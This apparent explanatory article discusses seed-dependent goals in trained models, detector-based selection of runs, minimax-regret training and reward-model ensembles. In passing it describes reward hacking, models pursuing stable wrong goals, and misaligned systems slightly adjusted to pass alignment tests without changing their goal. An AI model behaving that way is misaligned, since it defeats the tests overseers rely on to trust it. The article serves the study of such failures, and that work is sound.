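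$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\mathrm{CE}(y,f_\varepsilon)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f_\varepsilon)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *f* the probabilities the model gives to the options on one attempt, and *f̄* an average over attempts. CE is the cross-entropy, the same loss that classifiers minimize in training, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The share of the total error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes in the same way, and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

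The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

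Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

None of this measures variation between training runs. In the classical use of bias and variance, as the researchers explain, one retrains a model with different seeds or data. They kept each model fixed and varied only the random choice of words in its answers and, for some tasks, the examples in the prompt. With squared error, the two kinds of randomness separate as follows:

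$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-y)^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[Y]-y)^2}_{\text{bias common to all runs}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s])}_{\text{variation between runs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid s)]}_{\text{variation within a run}}$$

*Y* is the outcome of one attempt, *y* is the correct outcome, and *s* is the training seed. A study of fixed models counts only the last term, the variation within a run, as variance. It counts the other two, the common bias and the variation between runs, as bias. Suppose the library trains 20 copies, of which ten always mishandle "Please renew my card" and ten never do. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the common bias is 0.25, the variation between runs is 0.25, and the variation within a run is zero. Each failing copy has an error-incoherence of 0, although the seed alone determined which copies fail.

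A wrong rule that depends on the seed would therefore look like systematic bias in this study. Averaging answers wouldn't remove it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same.

The study is relevant to how often models pursue stable wrong goals, but critics have disputed what it shows. In a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a ratio is a poor measure of danger. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent even if it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He adds that bias can come from a lack of ability, as it did in the small networks that couldn't follow the algorithm's steps, which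 is different from a tendency to pursue something else. In a reply, the research team agreed with some of the criticism, conceded that parts of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency also has more than one possible explanation. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about as accurate. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one. In that case, the pattern would reflect the questions more than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* conjectures that many inconsistent errors occur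 because a model loses track of information from early in a long task while its values remain intact. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, a model could have a stable goal and still fail inconsistently.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a clear correct outcome to measure bias, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They suggest dividing bias into two parts. The first is how far a model's average behavior departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization belongs in the first part because it can happen even when the reward is correct. They worry most about the second part because they assume the first will approach zero as models become more capable. But if two goals fit the training equally well,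 greater capability is no reason to expect the departure to disappear in situations that training never covered.

The objection holds only as a claim about how often stable wrong goals explain errors. On long, difficult tasks with clear answers, the errors of these 2025 models were mostly inconsistent, so a stable wrong goal is a less likely explanation for most of them. If some model does have a stable wrong goal, the study provides no evidence about whether another seed would have given it a different one.

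## What follows for testing and training AI systems

Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents has learned a wrong goal. If goals vary with the seed, as rules did among the hundred copies of BERT, training again with a new seed might avoid that goal, but a good test result for one run would be weak evidence about the next. If every run learns the same wrong goal, testing one run is about as informative as testing a hundred, and a new seed won't help, so the developer has to change the data or the training method. The experiments include both patterns, sometimes in a single model, so developers can't safely assume either one.

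### Path dependence

Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, his co-author on the post about path dependence, count variation between seeds as one of eight related properties. Others include whether small changes to the setup affect the final model, whether researchers can predict the finished model from a half-trained one, and whether the effect of an early intervention lasts. Hubinger and Hebbar suspect that these properties are correlated but have no proof.

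A model is easier to examine early in training, while it is still simple. If path dependence is high, what a developer finds then will probably hold for the finished model, and an early intervention that makes the model answer honestly would probably last. If path dependence is low, later training can reorganize the network and remove both the property the developer checked and the effect of the intervention.

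If path dependence is high, two laboratories could follow the same recipe with slightly different code and get models with different goals, so neither could rely on the other's safety tests. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that if a model's abilities depend on the same details as its goals, a faulty copy of the procedure would also produce a less capable model, which the laboratory would notice. If path dependence is low, small differences in procedure matter little, and researchers can try to predict the outcome from general biases, such as a preference for simple solutions, without following each stage of training.

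Commenters on the post doubted that all machine learning is equally path-dependent. One pointed out that some training processes, including much reinforcement learning, clearly are path-dependent. The same commenter said low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. Someone replied, agreeing that path dependence probably varies between training processes and adding that developers could try to change it. The BERT experiments support the idea that developers can change it, since training the classifier first was enough to remove the clear clusters.

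The eight properties also don't always occur together. Copies of BERT near the middle of a basin tended to stay there, which is why Juneja and colleagues think early comparisons may predict the final heuristic. The small networks that learned to form questions from mixed data also depended on the seed, but many kept switching between rules until training stopped, so an early check of those runs would have been a poor predictor of the final rule.

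Brown and Young built a model that predicts their maze agents' preferences from the goals the agents were trained on. The model predicted worse when it used only the most recent goal, so earlier training mattered. A version that used all the goals but left out their order did nearly as well as the full model, so the order of the stages explained little of the variation.

Even when early events settle the outcome, a developer needs a check that can detect it. Yang and Park tried a linear probe, a simple readout of a network's internal numbers, on their 278 pretrained models before any fine-tuning. The tenth of the models with the best probe results included seven of the 15 that later generalized well, while a random tenth would be expected to include one or two. The probe is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, but about three quarters of the models in that top tenth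 were not among the 15.

### What a few runs can reveal

If a share *p* of all runs has some trait, the chance that *n* independent runs all lack it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a trait appears in 25% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of five runs is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. The table gives the same calculation for other traits, along with the number of runs a developer would need for a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once.

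| Share of runs with the trait | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 25% | 24% | 11 |
| 12% | 53% | 24 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 99% | 1,497 |

The 12% row corresponds to the smaller basin among the copies of BERT, and the last row to a trait as rare as the maze agent that was unique among 512. If a trait is absent from five runs, it could still appear in up to 45% of all runs, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred runs without it lower that limit to 3%.

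These figures assume that the test always detects the trait when it is present. If the test detects it only 80% of the time, the chance that five runs miss a trait present in 25% of runs is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%.

These estimates also assume that the runs are independent, which matters more for language models. Suppose the pretraining seed alone determines whether a model has the trait, and a quarter of pretraining runs produce it. Five fine-tunings of one pretrained model then count as a single observation, with a 75% chance of missing the trait. A developer who repeats only fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining, may greatly overestimate how much the repetitions reveal.

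Repeating pretraining soon becomes impractical. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. On the same chips, 1,497 runs would take about 18 years. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier models.

### Testing a model and testing a procedure

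A developer who releases one model may not need all those runs. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact, which is one particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it, including the network design, the data and the way of choosing initial weights. Even if only one run in 500 has a dangerous trait, the developer can use a good diagnostic set to determine whether the released model has it, without any retraining.

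A result about one trained model may not apply to other models trained the same way. The original BERT did better than all 25 of the new versions on the duplicate-question task QQP, and worse than all of them on a test of questions about text passages. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Still, thousands of papers have studied BERT, mostly using one or a few released copies, and some of their findings may apply only to those copies.

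Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly warn that an explanation of a model's behavior may be true of one checkpoint and false after retraining. So a developer who replaces a model with a retrained version has to test again. A laboratory that wants to claim that a *technique* makes models safer needs evidence about the training procedure from the start.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how misleading a single training run can be. The study used reinforcement learning to compare a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each, and measured how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs averaged about 0.06 higher, but the accuracy runs alone varied by 0.18. With only one run per reward, the study could have found a large advantage for faithfulness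 or a small one for accuracy.

Sellam and colleagues propose a method called the Multi-Bootstrap for comparisons like this. It draws new samples from the available seeds and test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average score. After many repetitions, the spread of the averages indicates how uncertain the result is. Where possible, the method compares each pretrained model with and without the technique, so that differences between pretrainings largely cancel out.

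Average performance over seeds helps show whether a technique usually works, but it can hide a minority of bad runs. If a quarter of the library's copies mishandled every polite command and the rest mishandled none, the average error would be 25%, the same as if every copy mishandled a quarter of them. The library will use only one copy, so it needs to know whether the errors are concentrated in some copies or spread across all of them. Reporting every run's score would show this.

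### Choosing among runs

If some runs learn the intended rule and others don't, a developer can train several and keep a good one. A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works out how well this could go. It imagines that 10% of trained systems are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer discards any system that fails and trains a new one until one passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this one is aligned is

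$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Only 18% of systems pass, so the developer would train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Using two such tests with independent errors would raise the chance to 90%, but the developer would have to train about 11 systems on average.

The post contrasts discarding runs that fail the test with penalizing failure in the training loss. If a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned system pass, training with the penalty will probably find that change and leave the goal as it was. The chance of alignment then stays near 10%. Discarding failures avoids this problem because no run is trained on the test result.

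The post concedes that selection helps less when good runs are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter also objected that the example treats each attempt as an independent chance of success, when most attempts may succeed or fail together. The attempts in the post use different training ideas. Runs that differ only in seed are even more likely to fail together, and selection cannot help if every run has the same wrong goal.

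A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the sharp division between training and testing. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect indicators of alignment, and that some are better used in training and others held back for testing. An indicator becomes less useful as an independent check once a developer trains on it, so the choice affects both what the developer can still measure and how often it must retrain.

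All of this requires a test that separates the rules. Teney and colleagues argue that in-distribution scores can't do this without further assumptions, because models with the same score can rely on different features. In their medical imaging example, a classifier has to recognize tumors in tissue images from hospitals that were not in its training data. The models' accuracy on images from familiar hospitals didn't correlate with their accuracy on either of two sets from new hospitals. The best model for one new set was typically not the best for the other.

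In-distribution scores can sometimes help with choosing a model. A developer who picked the fine-tuned BERT model with the best MNLI score would have avoided the bag-of-words cluster, but nobody could have known this without a diagnostic set.

A small number of labeled examples from the intended setting may be enough to choose between copies of a model. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from one group of new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and found a correlation of 99.87% between the models' accuracy on these images and their accuracy on the whole set. The library could label a few hundred messages from the branch where it plans to use the model and pick the copy that does best on them.

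Selecting among training runs can't produce a rule that none of them learned, so choosing among the hundred copies of BERT could not have fixed their shared failure on passives.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

The most direct remedy for a shared failure is to add training cases where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that the necessary share depends on the task. In one maze game, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training failed unless the cheese was elsewhere in roughly 10% of levels. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

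A designer who hasn't thought of the proxy won't know which cases to add. The study therefore tests a training method that looks for them automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level ℓ is how much reward it misses compared with the best possible policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average of *V*, the expected reward for the intended goal, over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A second part of the training program, called the adversary, chooses levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent then practices on those.

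Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, reward runs from 0 to 1, and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may produce such a mouse. But in a level where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret can be close to 1. An adversary that finds such levels will keep presenting them until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

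Two theorems generalize the example. The first applies when training may fall short of the optimum by some margin. If the separating levels make up no more of the training mixture than that margin, some policy within the margin pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the intended goal. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't estimate how likely training is to find it. The second theorem concerns worst-case regret. Any policy within a given margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within that margin of the best possible intended reward, whatever mixture of the same levels it meets later. This result assumes that the agent can observe everything about the level, and a weaker guarantee holds when it can't.

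Actual training methods only approximate the ideal. When the cheese was away from the corner in just 1% of levels, all the regret-based methods in the study learned to find it. The strongest combination edited levels to make similar ones and used a program that solved each maze to calculate regret exactly. It generalized well in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

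Exact regret is rarely available, so the study also estimated it by comparing the agent's current reward in a level with the highest it had earned there. This failed in the game with keys and chests because agents seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how much reward they were missing. The method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training with this estimate. When the training mixture contained no separating levels, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create them.

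The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the cases that separate the goals. The library clerk, for example, labeled messages by their last character, so by those labels Rule B has no regret on "Please renew my card". An adversary would find that message only if some reliable label counted it as a request. Likewise, a model that has learned to predict an engineer's opinion of code, rather than whether the code is correct, has no regret by the engineer's labels, so the search for high regret would never reveal the wrong goal.

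The results are mostly averages over seeds, so they don't show whether the method makes individual runs more alike. The method should do this if it stops the proxy goal from scoring almost as well as the intended one.

### Disagreement as a warning

Variation between runs causes problems, but it can also expose ambiguity in the training data. If the library trains 20 copies and they disagree on "Please renew my card", their disagreement shows the ambiguity before anyone has labeled the message. A librarian can then decide on the right answer and either add similar messages to the data or use them to choose among the copies, some of which may already be right. Comparing the copies doesn't reveal a mistake that all 20 make.

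How well this works depends on how different the runs are. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied reward models trained with different seeds. The models tended to disagree on out-of-distribution texts, especially when their pretraining seeds also differed. Combining several models into an ensemble reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run were not diverse enough, because the other members also overestimated the quality of the text that one member rated highest.

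A developer who looks for disagreement should therefore vary the pretraining seed if possible. If that is too expensive, the developer can instead use the penalties that Teney and colleagues use to make models rely on different features. In the tumor experiment, they kept a pretrained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. When they varied only the seed, accuracy on one group of new hospitals stayed close to 68%. When they trained 12 classifiers with the penalties, some did worse than that and others did better, with the best reaching about 82%. The fixed network already contained the information for a better rule, but ordinary retraining did not use it with any seed. Identifying the better classifier still required labeled images from the new hospitals.
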